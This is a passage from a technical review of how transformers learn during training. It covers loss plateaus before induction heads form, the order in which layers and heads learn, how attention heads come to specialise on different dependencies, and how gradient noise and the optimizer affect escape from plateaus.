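They also trained three-layer networks with one head per layer, in which any two layers can form an induction head. The starting weights determined which pair formed one, but not in a simple way. One circuit seemed to need a large starting weight that belonged to a competing circuit.

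### A plateau that depends on the starting weights

In *How Transformers Get Rich*, Wang, E and colleagues (2024) analysed a plateau whose length does depend on the size of the starting weights. Their network has to learn a simple rule and an induction head at the same time. The input is a sequence of L random numbers, and the target has two parts:

first part = r/(1 + r) × x(L−2)

second part = 1/(1 + r) × Σ x(s) × softmax( w*² × x(L) × x(s−1) )

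The first part copies the number two places before the last. Wang and colleagues call it a 4-gram component, because predicting the next number this way uses the last three. The second part averages the numbers whose predecessors resemble the last number. The constant r sets the relative size of the two parts, and w* sets how much more weight the average gives to closer matches.

The model has two layers and six trainable parameters, which all start at the same small value σ. Wang and colleagues first train the first layer's only parameter until that layer copies to each position the number before it. They then fix that parameter and train the second layer, which has two heads. One head attends by position only and learns the first part of the target, and the other attends by content and learns the second part.

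For small σ, long sequences, a w* that is not too large and an r that is not too small, the second stage of training has four phases:

1. In a time that does not grow with L, the loss on the first part falls by at least 99 percent, while at least 99 percent of the loss on the second part remains.
2. The loss on the second part stays on a plateau for a time of order (1 + r)² × L × ln(1/σ) / w*².
3. The second part's loss then falls by 99 percent.
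4. The loss on both parts goes to zero, as 1/t or faster for the first and exponentially for the second.

Ignoring constants, doubling L doubles the length of the plateau, and so does reducing σ from 0.01 to 0.0001. Increasing r from 1 to 3 makes the plateau four times as long, because the second part of the target is then half as large and contributes a quarter as much to the loss.

The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the example with x and y. The content head's score is a product of a query weight and a key weight, which start equal and stay equal, so each grows at a rate proportional to its own size. The position head's score depends on a single number, which can grow at a normal rate from the start. The model therefore learns the two parts of the target at different times, even when they are equally large.

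The theorem's bounds on when the drop starts and ends have the same order of magnitude, so they alone do not prove that the drop is abrupt. The evidence that it is abrupt comes from the exponential growth of the query and key weights and from the simulations. The formula leaves out the time needed to train the first layer. That time also grows as σ shrinks, because the first layer affects the output only through the second layer's small weights.

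Simulations with L = 40, r = 1 and σ = 0.01 went through the four phases, both with normally distributed inputs and with inputs of either 1 or −1. A version with 100-dimensional weights also learned the simple rule first.

Wang and colleagues then trained both layers of a standard two-layer transformer at once on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The positional weights grew early. The query and key weights grew slowly at first and then faster, and the loss dropped from a plateau as their growth sped up. This fits the theory, but the experiment tracked only the overall size of these weights, so it does not show that an induction head caused the drop.

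### When a longer context helps

In these theories, a longer sequence always means a longer plateau, but language models can do the opposite. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads appeared later when the context was shorter, and not at all when it was 16 tokens or fewer.

The theoretical tasks have a fixed number of useful tokens, so extra length adds only distractions. In ordinary text, a longer context also contains more repeated pairs of tokens, which an induction head can use. The added repetition alone may not explain the reversal. In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, the plateau depends on T/B, so repetition would have to grow faster than the context to make the plateau shorter. Varying repetition separately from context length affected how quickly the heads strengthened after they appeared. Its effect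 on when they appeared was not statistically significant, although the estimated correlation of −0.64 was fairly large.

A rule can be harder to learn when it depends on a medium number of tokens than when it depends on very few or very many. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on strings of bits followed by a second string of the same length. Each bit in the second string was the parity of a fixed set of bits in the first, meaning it was 1 if the set contained an odd number of ones. The networks always learned the rule when these sets were very small or very large. Sets of medium size became harder to learn as the strings grew, and with 32 bits the networks did not learn them at all. One likely reason is that there are more possible sets of medium size. For example, there are 560 ways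 to choose 3 bits out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8.

In a second task, longer sequences did make learning more abrupt. The networks had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each cell's new value depended on the old values of itself and its two neighbours. With 512 cells, the networks made no progress unless the researchers added the correct pattern to the attention scores, and then they learned the task immediately. However, the number of tokens per batch was fixed, so longer rows also meant fewer examples in each batch.

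The random seed also affects the length of a plateau. Baherwani and colleagues examined ten training runs for each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. Runs of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different times, and some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and all ten runs succeeded at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. The formulas above don't predict this spread because they assume that training starts from zero or from identical weights.

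### Which part learns first

Zucchet and colleagues' output weight grows before attention does, and so does γ in the induction-head model. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) had already reported a similar order. Its sequences imitated the letter pairs in Shakespeare, except that each of a few trigger characters was always followed by the same character within a sequence. The character that followed a trigger changed from one sequence to the next, so the network had to find it in the context. The other pairs followed fixed probabilities, which the network could memorise.

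When the triggers were the same in every sequence, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the characters after them with over 99 percent accuracy, while a one-layer network reached about 55 percent. Bietti and colleagues studied the order of learning in a simpler two-layer network, in which many weights stayed at random values. It learned the fixed pairs first. Next, the second layer's output matrix learned to turn a retrieved character into a prediction of that character. Attention became focused only after that.

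The output matrix can learn while attention is still uniform because the correct character follows every earlier occurrence of the trigger and so is more common than usual in the average of the context. Bietti and colleagues show that a few gradient steps on the population loss, taken from the output downwards, can recover the right associations.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) tests whether this order is necessary. In its main task, the network must decide whether a string of any length contains a particular symbol, and must learn which symbol from labelled examples. The model has one attention head, with one attention score and one output weight per symbol. When both layers trained together on a 50-symbol alphabet, the output weight for the correct symbol rose above the others first. Attention began to favour that symbol at about step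 31 and had nearly settled on it by step 127.

They prove that training only the attention scores fails for at least one choice of the symbol, whatever the fixed output weights are. Training only the output weights fails in the same way, as does taking a single step on attention from a uniform start and then training the output weights for any length of time. Training succeeds for every symbol when it takes one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, and then trains the output weights further. The first output step is needed because the gradient on attention depends on differences between the output weights, and it provides no useful signal until those differences reflect the correct symbol.

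In experiments, the three-stage schedule matched joint training on five of six tasks. On the sixth, in which the string had to contain both of two symbols, the schedule reached 93 percent accuracy, compared with 99 percent for joint training and 94 percent for training attention alone. The network for that task had four heads with random output weights, and Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that some heads happened to favour one of the symbols from the start. In another task, the output was ahead of attention only briefly, and attention finished first.

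The theories do not all have the same order:

| Account | Order of learning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Zucchet and colleagues, regression | output, then attention | attention has no gradient while the output weight is zero |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | output, second-layer attention, first-layer attention | all weights start at zero and train together |
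| Bietti and colleagues | memorised pairs, output, attention | observed when all trainable weights learn together |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | usually output, then attention | observed in joint training; proved sufficient in a staged schedule |
| Edelman and colleagues, minimal model | second layer, then first layer | the first layer has no gradient while the second is zero |
| Wang and colleagues | first layer, then position head, then content head | layers train in turn |
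| Nichani and colleagues | first layer, then second layer | layers train in turn, with the output already fixed |

Much of the disagreement comes from the training schedules. Nichani et al. and Wang et al. both use schedules that train the first layer first. This works because the later parts of the model start with useful values. Nichani et al. fix the output and start the second layer at a small positive β₀, and Wang et al. start all their weights at a small positive value.

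When all the weights start at or near zero and train together, the first part to learn is the one that can reduce the loss while the others are still in their starting state. The output weights can learn from uniform attention because it provides an average over the tokens, which is a poor signal but a usable one. While the output weights are zero, changing the attention has no effect on the loss, so attention has no gradient to learn from.

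Connecting the parts differently can change this. Gibson and colleagues studied a direct path through the residual stream, which gives the first layer a weak signal of its own. The models that learn first-layer attention last either lack this path or do not train it.

The order can also be hard to see in a loss curve. In the recall task of Zucchet and colleagues, both attention layers sharpened at the same time and the loss dropped only once. This is compatible with the strict order proved for the three-number model, where most of the plateau passes before second-layer attention forms and first-layer attention follows quickly.

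## How several attention heads learn several dependencies

A token with several parents needs several attention patterns, so the network has to divide the parents among its heads. Nichani and colleagues showed what such a division looks like and that trained networks learn it, but they did not explain how gradient descent produces it.

### One head for each parent

In the multi-parent task, every token except the roots has k parents, and the transition table has one row for each combination of parent tokens. With 10 symbols and two parents, the table has 100 rows. The target is the token that follows the sequence, and it also has k parents.

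Their solution, Construction 2, uses k heads in the first layer. At each position, each head copies a different parent of that position's token. At the last position, the heads instead copy the parents of the missing next token. The second layer scores each position by how many parents match and averages the tokens at positions where all k match, as in Varre and colleagues' n-gram construction.

If each token in the earlier sequence A B A C A B A depends on the previous two, the next token's parents are B and A. Position 4 has the same parents and holds a C. The last position, which holds an A, also counts as a match because the second layer compares that position's copies with themselves. The network therefore gives C and A probability one half each, while the trigram estimator would give C probability one. This extra match matters less as the number of real matches grows.

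Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers, with k heads in each layer, on three such graphs. In the first graph, each token depended on the previous two tokens; in the second, on the previous three; and in the third, on the previous token and one about halfway back to the start. In all three, each first-layer head ended up attending to one parent.

The single-parent experiments started with every weight at zero, but these runs needed small random initial attention weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to make the heads different from each other. If two heads have the same weights and the rest of the network uses their outputs in the same way, swapping them changes nothing, so they receive the same gradient. They stay identical after every update, even with random batches, because both heads process the same batch. Together, they can do no more than one head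 with a larger output.

Random starting weights make the heads slightly different, but this alone does not explain why they learn to attend to different parents, since they could all still learn to attend to the most informative one. Nichani and colleagues left the analysis of this case to future work.

### All heads learn the same dependency first

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion studied this problem in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*. Their sequences use 50 symbols, and each token depends on the previous 12, which form three consecutive groups of four. Each group has its own matrix, which multiplies the average of the group's one-hot codes. The three results are added, and a softmax turns the sum into probabilities for the next token.

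The three matrices are random orthogonal matrices multiplied by 28.9, 17 and 10, so the most recent group matters most. If the tokens were independent, the groups would contribute about 68, 24 and 8 percent of the variance of the scores in the softmax. Because the matrices stay the same throughout training, the network can store them in its weights and needs only one attention layer instead of the two in an induction head.

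The network was an ordinary one-layer transformer with three heads and a feedforward layer. It trained on 9,000 sequences with AdamW. Attention started out uniform and then changed as follows:

| Training step | What the three heads attended to |
|---|---|
| 60 | all three mainly to the most important group |
| 300 | two to the most important group, one to the second |
| 1,000 | each to a different group |

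Yüksel and colleagues call the early phase competitive and the later one cooperative. In Varre and colleagues' two-head trigram run, the heads overlapped in the same way before they separated.

The network's predictions went through matching stages. The researchers compared them with the true rule restricted to the most important group, to the top two groups, and to all three. The predictions came close to each version in turn, then moved away from the first two as the network began to use more tokens. They also came close in turn to those of transformers that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens. This suggests that at each stage, the network learned where to attend and what to do with the tokens there at about the same time.

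The heads can predict equally well without specialising this neatly. Suppose the scores are A₁ times the previous token plus A₂ times the one before it. One head could give these tokens weights of 2/3 and 1/3 and apply the matrix 2A₁ − A₂, while another gives them weights of 1/3 and 2/3 and applies 2A₂ − A₁. Their outputs add up to the same scores. In the paper's main experiments, however, training always found the solution with one group per head.

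### What changes the stages

The stages still appeared when the researchers removed the feedforward layer, layer normalisation and residual connections, and merged each head's query and key matrices into one. They used this minimal model, with groups of two tokens instead of four, to test what the stages depend on.

Smaller random starting weights in the attention matrices slowed learning. When these weights started at zero, and so were identical in all heads, the network learned only the most important group.

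The number of stages also depended on how much the groups differed in importance. When each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, the loss fell in three stages. At 1.3 times, the stages were less distinct. When all three matrices were equally large, the network learned in only two stages, first one group and then the other two together. Random differences between the heads presumably decided which group came first.

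With less training data, the network completed fewer stages before its validation loss stopped improving. For example, a network trained on 600 sequences gave the third group very little attention, even after it had begun to overfit.

The main pattern persisted with plain stochastic gradient descent, with fresh data at every step and with two layers. It also persisted when the most distant group was the most important, so it does not depend on a preference for recent tokens. When the groups overlapped, the order varied because it was no longer clear which tokens mattered most.

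### Why identical heads stop after one dependency

For their proofs, Yüksel and colleagues use the regression task of Zucchet and colleagues, but with several relevant positions and several heads. The target is the sum of the input vectors at the h relevant positions, each multiplied by a different fixed matrix. The network has h heads, and head k has its own attention weights s_k over the T positions and its own trainable matrix V_k.

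The input vectors are uncorrelated across positions, and their entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1. The loss then has a simple form. The network as a whole applies the matrix

M_j = Σ s_k(j) V_k

to the vector at position j, where the sum runs over the heads. Apart from a constant due to noise in the target, the loss is half the squared difference between M_j and the correct matrix, summed over positions. The correct matrix is zero at irrelevant positions.

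The T correct matrices together form a three-dimensional array of numbers, or tensor. Each head contributes one matrix multiplied by one list of attention weights, so training amounts to building the tensor from h such products, a problem known as tensor factorisation.

Let m₁ > m₂ > … be the sizes of the correct matrices, and let these matrices be orthogonal to each other, as the paper assumes. If all the heads are identical, they share one list of attention weights s. With the best possible matrix for that list, they reduce the squared error by

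Σ m_j² s(j)² / Σ s(j)².

This is a weighted average of the m_j², so it is largest when all the attention is on position 1. Any attention to position 2 makes the predictions worse, so identical heads stay on position 1. This explains why the minimal model stopped after one group when its heads started out equal.

By Theorem 1, gradient flow takes identical heads to this solution if two conditions hold at the start. Position 1 must have at least as much attention as any other position, and the heads' common matrix must be at least as well aligned with the first correct matrix as with any other. Uniform attention and zero matrices satisfy both. At the end, each head attends only to position 1 and supplies 1/h of the matrix for that position.

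Theorem 2 extends this to heads that start out slightly different. If the heads initially differ from a common starting point by at most ε, their differences grow no faster than ε e^(ct), where c is a constant. This bound holds up to time log(1/ε)/(2c), when the differences are still at most √ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the guaranteed time. The theorem gives a lower bound on how long the heads stay close but no upper bound, because it does not show that they later separate.

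### How one head leaves

Heads that can differ from one another can reduce the error further. Suppose one head moves 10 percent of its attention to position 2 and keeps 90 percent on position 1, while the others stay on position 1. To apply the correct matrix at position 2, the moving head needs a matrix ten times as large. It then also applies nine times the correct matrix to the vector at position 1, where that matrix does not belong. The other heads can cancel this term by together applying its negative at position 1. As the moving head shifts more attention to position 2, the other heads have less to cancel.

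Yüksel and colleagues saw this cancellation in simulations of the regression task and in the minimal transformer. When one transformer head moved to the second group, the matrices of the other two became negatively aligned with that group's matrix. When another head moved to the third group, the matrix of the head that had not moved became negatively aligned with the third group's matrix. This is better evidence for the theory than the stages alone, which many other theories also predict.

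Their equations also give a rough time for a head to leave, though the paper does not calculate it. Let ε now be the moving head's attention to position 2, and v the size of its matrix in the direction of the correct matrix for position 2. If the rest of its attention is on position 1, the other heads attend only to position 1, and they cancel its errors immediately, then while ε is small,

dv/dt ≈ m₂ε and dε/dt ≈ 2m₂ε²v.

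The attention weight grows slowly because of the factor ε². A softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one position responds weakly to changes in its scores. The factor is squared because this weak response reduces both the gradient on the scores and the effect of the score changes on the attention.

Starting from ε₀ and v = 0, these equations give ε = ε₀ e^(v²), and both ε and v diverge at time √π/(2m₂ε₀), or about 0.89/(m₂ε₀). For m₂ = 1.7 and ε₀ = 0.01, that is 52 time units. The time is inversely proportional to the initial attention ε₀, as it was for the product of three small weights in the previous section. It does not include the time one head first takes to become different from the others.

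Theorem 4 proves that the moving head ends up attending only to position 2, but under special conditions:

- the other heads attend only to position 1 and adjust their matrices instantly;
- the moving head's attention and matrix both favour position 2 at least as much as the remaining relevant positions;
- it also gives a little attention to some position other than 1 and 2;
- the loss has already fallen below its level on the plateau;
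- the moving head never returns to position 1.

The last condition is an assumption about the whole run, not just its starting point. The other conditions are less restrictive than they look. If the moving head attends even slightly more to position 2, its matrix soon grows enough for the loss to fall below the plateau.

A head that splits its attention between positions 1 and 2 can predict as well as one that attends only to position 2, because the other heads can cancel its errors exactly. The loss therefore has a flat valley of equally good solutions. The proof shows that the small amount of attention to a third position causes a slow drift along this valley, towards the solution where each head attends to one position. It does not give a speed for this drift, which could be very slow.

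Theorem 3 shows that if the real heads start close to the simplified equations, they follow those equations for a limited time. Theorem 5 extends Theorem 4 to later heads. No theorem covers a single run from uniform attention through all the stages.

### From saddle to saddle

Researchers call this kind of training saddle-to-saddle dynamics. The weights pass close to one saddle after another. The loss plateaus near each saddle and drops as the weights move to the next.

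The simulated regression task had 40 positions, three of them relevant, with correct matrices of sizes 2.89, 1.7 and 1. Before the network has learned anything, the squared error is the sum of the squared sizes, 12.24. It should plateau near 3.89 after the network learns the first matrix, and near 1 after it learns the second. In the simulation, the second stage began at about time 25 and the third at about time 300.

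Training can approach these saddles but never reach them, because a softmax puts all its attention on one position only if the difference in scores is infinite. In this respect they are like the near-stationary points of Varre and colleagues. The initial plateau does not begin at a saddle, because the matrices have a nonzero gradient from the first step, as in Zucchet and colleagues' model.

*Transformers Learn through Gradual Rank Increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result about the weights inside the attention layers. If the weight matrices are diagonal and the starting weights are very small, the difference between the current and starting weights gains rank in steps. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses, so a stage here adds a direction to the weights, whereas a stage in the theory of Yüksel and colleagues adds an attention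 pattern.

Linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, can also learn in stages. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied networks that learn to do linear regression from examples in the context. The loss dropped only once when each head had a single merged key-query matrix, but with separate key and query matrices it dropped several times, as the network learned to use one principal component of the inputs after another. The stages can therefore depend on how a model represents its weights. This is a reason for caution about theories that merge the two matrices, although merging them made little difference in the experiments of Yüksel and colleagues.

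### Assigning the heads in advance

If each head is matched to a different parent from the start, the heads do not compete for the same parent. Chen and colleagues assume this in their proof for tokens with several parents. Their first layer has one head for each distance in a fixed window, and each head starts with a higher score for its own distance than for any other.

They describe this as slightly breaking the symmetry between the heads, but their theorem requires a large difference. Each head must start with at least (15/14)^(−1/(2H)) of its attention on its own distance, where H is the number of heads. This works out to about 99 percent for three heads, so the heads are almost completely specialised before training begins.

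The feedforward network learns which heads to use in the first stage of training, while the attention layers stay fixed. It has a trainable weight for every set of heads up to a certain size, and the weight of the most informative set grows exponentially relative to the others. When the first attention layer trains afterwards, it only has to sharpen patterns it already has. In this setup, the network therefore selects all the parents at once rather than one in each training stage.

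Cheng and colleagues use the training objective to make different heads attend to different parents. They note that an objective based on ordinary mutual information can cause what they call head collapse, in which several heads attend to the same parent and neglect others. They therefore give each head a different reference table, which holds the probabilities of the next token given just one of its parents, averaged over the others. A head scores well only if it attends to a position that fits its table.

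This works only if the tables differ from parent to parent, which Cheng and colleagues assume. The assumption fails when the parents are independent and have the same distribution, and the rule treats them the same way. For example, two such parents have identical tables if a token is 1 only when both of them are 1.

### When neither parent is informative alone

Some rules produce almost no signal in the gradient. Suppose the tokens are bits, and one token is the exclusive-or of two parent tokens, so it is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If the parents are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, knowing only one of them doesn't help predict the token. Each parent has zero mutual information with the token, although the two together determine it.

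In Construction 2, the second layer compares the parents of an earlier token with the parents of the target. For exclusive-or, the outcomes are as follows:

| Parents that match | How often | Is the earlier token equal to the target? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/4 | always |
| exactly one | 1/2 | never |
| both | 1/4 | always |

Giving a position a slightly higher score for each matching parent shifts attention toward positions where both match, but away from positions where neither matches, which also hold the correct answer. To first order, the two effects cancel. Even if both heads already attend to the right parents, a score of β per match raises the average weight on the correct bit from 0.5 to only about 0.5 + β²/8, or 0.50125 for β = 0.1. Once β is large, only positions where both parents match receive much attention and the construction works as usual, but the gradient toward larger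 β is very small at first.

With uniform attention, the signal is even weaker, because a head can reduce the loss by attending to one parent only to the extent that another head already attends to the other. Similarly, changing u has little effect on the product uv when v is near zero.

The theory of Yüksel and colleagues does not cover this case. In their setting, each group contributes separately to a sum, so each group is useful even if the network does not use the others.

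The measure that Chen and colleagues use can detect some exclusive-or rules, because it scores sets of tokens jointly. It multiplies a set's chi-squared information about the next token by the probability of the set's particular values, which penalises large sets. Suppose each bit in a sequence is the exclusive-or of the previous two, flipped with probability 0.1. The previous two bits together score 0.16, while either one alone scores zero.

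However, the token three places back scores 0.205, higher than the pair's score. The previous token is itself roughly the exclusive-or of the two tokens before it. Substituting this into the rule cancels the token two places back and leaves the token three places back. That token agrees with the current token 82 percent of the time, so the measure would select it instead of the true parents, although it is not a parent. If the flip probability is 0.2, the pair scores higher, at 0.09 against 0.065. The argument that no earlier token carries more information than the parent holds when there is one parent, but it fails when there are several and each is considered separately.

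Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced a measure of this kind of difficulty called leap complexity. It applies to rules written as sums of products of inputs, with each bit written as 1 or −1 so that exclusive-or becomes multiplication (up to a change of sign). The leap is the largest number of new inputs that a network has to discover at once when it learns the terms in the order that keeps this number smallest. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂ has a leap of 1, because x₁ is useful alone and then makes x₂ useful. The rule x₁x₂ has a leap of 2, because the network has to discover both inputs together.

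They conjecture that the time to learn a rule that depends on a few of d inputs grows roughly as d², or as d to the power of the leap if the leap is greater than 2. By this estimate, learning time grows no faster with d for an exclusive-or of two parents than for a rule with a leap of 1, but it grows faster for an exclusive-or of three. The conjecture is about fully connected networks, and they proved a version of it only for a class of functions and under extra assumptions about training. It is at least consistent with the experiments of Baherwani and colleagues, in which transformers always learned such rules when the number of relevant bits was very small.

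Randomly drawn transition tables almost never produce a pure exclusive-or. With two binary parents, the table has four probabilities for the symbol 1, one for each combination of parents. A pure exclusive-or requires these probabilities to balance exactly, so that neither parent has an effect of its own. If the four probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an exact balance has probability zero. On average, the two parents' separate effects and their interaction each account for a third of the variance between the four probabilities.

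The parents' own effects become a smaller share as the table grows. For k independent, uniformly distributed parents and S symbols, each parent's share is (S − 1)/(S^k − 1). With 10 symbols, this is about 9 percent for two parents and 0.9 percent for three. Random tables with many symbols and several parents therefore come close to the exclusive-or case, so the heads get only a weak signal about where to attend.

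## What gradient noise and the optimizer do at a plateau

Most of the theories so far follow the population gradient, so their plateaus end without noise. Real training runs use random batches and usually an optimizer such as Adam. This raises three separate questions: whether noise-free gradient descent can leave a plateau at all, whether noise makes it leave sooner, and how much the optimizer changes the plateau's length. Experiments tend to mix these questions because changing the batch size or the learning rate affects more than the noise.

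### Leaving without noise

The general theory mostly concerns strict saddles, where the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) summarises its main results. Lee and colleagues proved in 2016 that gradient descent from a random starting point has probability zero of ending at a strict saddle. For example, gradient descent on the loss ½(x² − y²) reaches the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero, which almost surely doesn't happen with a random start.

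This result puts no limit on the waiting time. Du and colleagues showed in 2017 that gradient descent without noise can take exponentially long to pass a series of saddles. While the weights are near one saddle, they may be shrinking along the direction in which they must grow to leave the next. Suppose they shrink at rate 1 and later grow at rate ½. A wait of length t then multiplies their component along that direction by e^(−t), and reversing this takes time 2t. If this happens at every saddle, each wait is at least twice as long as the one before, and the tenth is at least 512 times as long as the first.

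Rawal and DeWeese note that these results do not cover high-order saddles, where the Hessian need not have a negative eigenvalue. They prove that noise-free training escapes such a saddle in deep fully connected networks with small starting weights, if the inputs and targets are somewhat correlated. The escape time grows as it does for the products of small weights in the section on plateau length. Noise-free descent can therefore escape both kinds of saddle, but it may take impractically long.

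### When noise helps

Near a strict saddle, gradient noise acts like a larger starting displacement. Let η be the learning rate, −λ the curvature in the escape direction, and s the standard deviation of the gradient noise in that direction. The accumulated noise has about the same effect as starting s√(η/(2λ)) away from the saddle. If the weights are already further away than that, the noise makes little difference. Otherwise, ten times as much noise shortens the escape by at most 2.3/(ηλ) steps, because the displacement grows exponentially.

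Ge and colleagues (2015) and Jin and colleagues (2017) used this idea to prove guarantees of efficient escape. The method of Jin and colleagues adds a small random perturbation, equally likely to point in any direction, when the gradient is small. For escape, the noise must have a component along the escape direction. For ordinary stochastic gradients, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) require the squared component of the gradient along the direction of most negative curvature to stay, on average, above a fixed positive level.

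Mini-batch noise can fail this condition. It comes from differences between training examples, so there is no noise along a direction in which no example has a gradient. Random batches therefore cannot separate identical heads. They also cannot switch on an idle head in the construction of Varre and colleagues, because the head's gradient is exactly zero for every sequence, not just on average.

Independent noise would help a lot at such points, especially if the product has three factors. In the earlier example, three equal weights that start at 0.0001 took about 10,000 time units to grow to one half. Noise that spreads each weight by 0.01 in one time unit would reduce this to a few tens. Mini-batch noise would not speed up growth this way, because it shrinks with the square of the weights.

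### A task in which noise seemed to prolong the plateau

In *Marginals Before Conditionals*, Mihir Sahasrabudhe tested how noise affects a plateau. The task is to look up a four-character answer from a six-character string and a two-character selector. Each string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which one is correct. A network that ignores the selector can at best give each answer a probability of 1/K, for a loss of log K. The loss can reach zero only if the network uses the selector.

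The network was a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights, trained with AdamW, usually in batches of 128 examples at a learning rate of 0.001. Its loss fell to log K within a few hundred steps, stayed there for up to thousands of steps, and then dropped almost to zero. The plateau averaged 1.01 times log K for K from 3 to 36.

The length of the plateau depended on the number of different examples, D, which is the number of strings times K. Sahasrabudhe measured the number of steps until the loss fell below half of log K. With D = 10,000, this took about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With D = 20,000, it took about 3,950 steps, regardless of K. As D rose from 3,000 to 36,000, the number of steps grew from 450 to 8,750, roughly as D^1.19. Most of this growth reflects the time needed to go through more examples, since the number of passes through the dataset rose only from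 19 for the smallest to 31 for the largest.

To test the effect of noise, Sahasrabudhe changed the batch size, with K = 20 and D = 20,000:

| Batch size | Steps until the drop | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

The paper labels the last column "tokens", but the numbers are steps multiplied by batch size. The smallest batch needed 1.8 times as many examples as the best ones. In a second experiment, with the batch size fixed at 128, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the wait from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, a factor of 3.6. At 0.005, the network never left the plateau.

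In a third experiment, some examples had a wrong answer, drawn from the candidates for the same string. When 20 percent of the examples had wrong answers, the network needed 16 times as many examples as when none did. Wrong answers also make the selector less informative, so Sahasrabudhe does not treat this as a test of noise alone.

### The proposed entropic force

Noise made the waits longer, whereas it should have helped the network escape if the plateau were a local minimum. Sahasrabudhe therefore proposes that noise holds the network near the simpler solution through an entropic force, an idea from Ziyin and colleagues (2024). In physics, an entropic force arises from random motion rather than from a difference in energy. In training, noise can similarly push the weights in a consistent direction even though its average is zero.

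A loss that depends only on the product uv shows how this is possible. Let g be the derivative of one batch's loss with respect to the product. A step of gradient descent changes u to u − ηgv and v to v − ηgu. Multiplying out gives

new u² − v² = (old u² − v²) × (1 − η²g²).

With small steps, the difference between u² and v² therefore shrinks whatever the sign of g. Noise makes the two weights equal in size even though the loss depends only on their product.

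The same model suggests how noise could hold weights near zero. Suppose u and v are equal and small, and each batch multiplies them by 1 + ηg, where g now stands for the downward slope, with mean G and standard deviation S. Random multiplication has a cost: a 50 percent increase followed by a 50 percent decrease leaves only 75 percent. The logarithm of the weights therefore grows by about

ηG − ½η²S²

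per step. Growth stops in a typical run if η is above 2G/S². Smaller batches make S larger, so they and higher learning rates would both delay the escape.

This effect can be tiny. In the two-symbol example used to explain the cancelling errors, G was 0.12 and the variance of g for a single sequence is about 0.046. Even with one sequence per batch, noise would stop the growth only at a learning rate of about 5. For the effect to matter at ordinary learning rates, g would have to vary far more between sequences than it does in that example.

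Sahasrabudhe also cites a result by Wang and Wu (2023) that mini-batch noise falls mainly along directions of high curvature. At the measured saddle, the weights escape along other directions. This could explain why noise doesn't help them escape, but not why it would delay them. On a purely quadratic saddle, noise in a steep direction doesn't affect growth in a flat one. A delay requires the noise to interact with the growing weights, as it does in the product model.

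### How strong the evidence is

Most of these results come from a single random seed. Where Sahasrabudhe ran three seeds, the standard deviation of the wait was between 22 and 71 percent of its mean. The paper also reports waits of 3,200, 3,950 and about 8,700 steps for what appears to be the same setting, with K = 20. That spread is larger than the 1.8-fold effect of batch size.

In the three-seed runs, the mean wait did not rise steadily with learning rate either. With 10,000 examples, it was 5,950 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, 9,867 at 0.005 and 8,533 at 0.007. With 20,000 examples, it jumped from 5,750 steps at 0.002 to 30,300 at 0.003. For every dataset size tested, some runs failed once the rate was high enough. It is therefore fairly clear that a high learning rate can prolong this plateau, but much less clear that noise is the reason.

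AdamW's learning rate also scales every step and the weight decay. Even without noise, steps that are too large can make training fail. The dataset has only 20,000 short examples, so one could repeat the experiment with all of them in every batch. If high learning rates still prolonged the plateau, mini-batch noise could not be the cause.

The learning-rate warm-up may explain the slower result for batches of 512. Training used reduced learning rates for the first 500 steps, and this run left the plateau after only 1,000 steps, so half its time before the transition was spent in the warm-up.

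Adam's step scaling further complicates the interpretation. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the noise is much larger than the signal, the divisor is roughly the size of the noise, so the random part of each step is about the same for any batch size. The useful part then grows with the square root of the batch size.

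On this account, a batch of 32 at a learning rate of 0.001 should need the same number of examples as a batch of 128 at 0.002, because the useful and the random movement each add up to the same total in both settings. The measured numbers were 742,000 and 966,000, which are close given the variation between seeds. This gives some support to the view that noise explains both experiments, but it points to the ratio of signal to noise in Adam's steps, and an entropic force is only one way that ratio could matter.

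The curvatures are also hard to relate to the length of the plateau, because an unscaled Hessian is a poor guide to how fast Adam escapes. The most negative curvature was about −0.005. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need 200,000 steps to move e times further from the saddle in that direction. The network left the plateau in fewer than 9,000 steps, so either Adam's rescaling must have made a large difference or the network took a different path out.

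It is also uncertain whether the results apply to the hidden-graph or Markov tasks. The lookup table stays the same throughout training, so the network has to memorise thousands of separate associations, whereas in a Markov task with fresh chains it has to find one attention pattern that works for every sequence.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences at a fixed learning rate. With smaller batches, induction heads appeared after more updates but fewer tokens. In a fit to 35 models, the number of updates was proportional to B^−0.37, where B is the batch size, so quartering the batch size increased the number of updates by two thirds but reduced the number of tokens by almost 60 percent. In the lookup task, by contrast, quartering the batch size from 128 to 32 increased both.

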